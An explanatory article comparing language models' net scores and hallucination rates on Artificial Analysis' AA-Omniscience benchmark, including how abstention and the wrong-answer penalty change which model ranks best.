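Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published results in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. The new version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

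More knowledge explains much of this progress. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 79 − 67 = 12% wrongly. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partial answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%.

Results from earlier Claude models show that a higher net score doesn't require more abstention. The table lists them alongside those of Fable 5.2. The figures for wrong answers, and some others, are calculated from the published figures.

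| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and that the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out. If wrong answers had been penalised by more than 1 point each, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a net score 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

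Google's Gemini 4 models abstain much more readily. Two of them, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest in the current test. So training can make a leading model decline almost every question it would otherwise get wrong. However, versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67. The Gemini models score lower even though they rarely answer wrongly, so they must get fewer questions right, at most about two thirds.

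Which model is better depends on the penalty *L*. At *L* = 3, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate would score higher if it answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

Some very small models also have low hallucination rates, probably because they decline most questions. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate in the current test, at 8%. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, at 1%.

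Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI changed the published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes meant to make the figures reflect the performance of the available model. Astra had a much lower rate than Sol in both versions, but its published rate halved without any new training.
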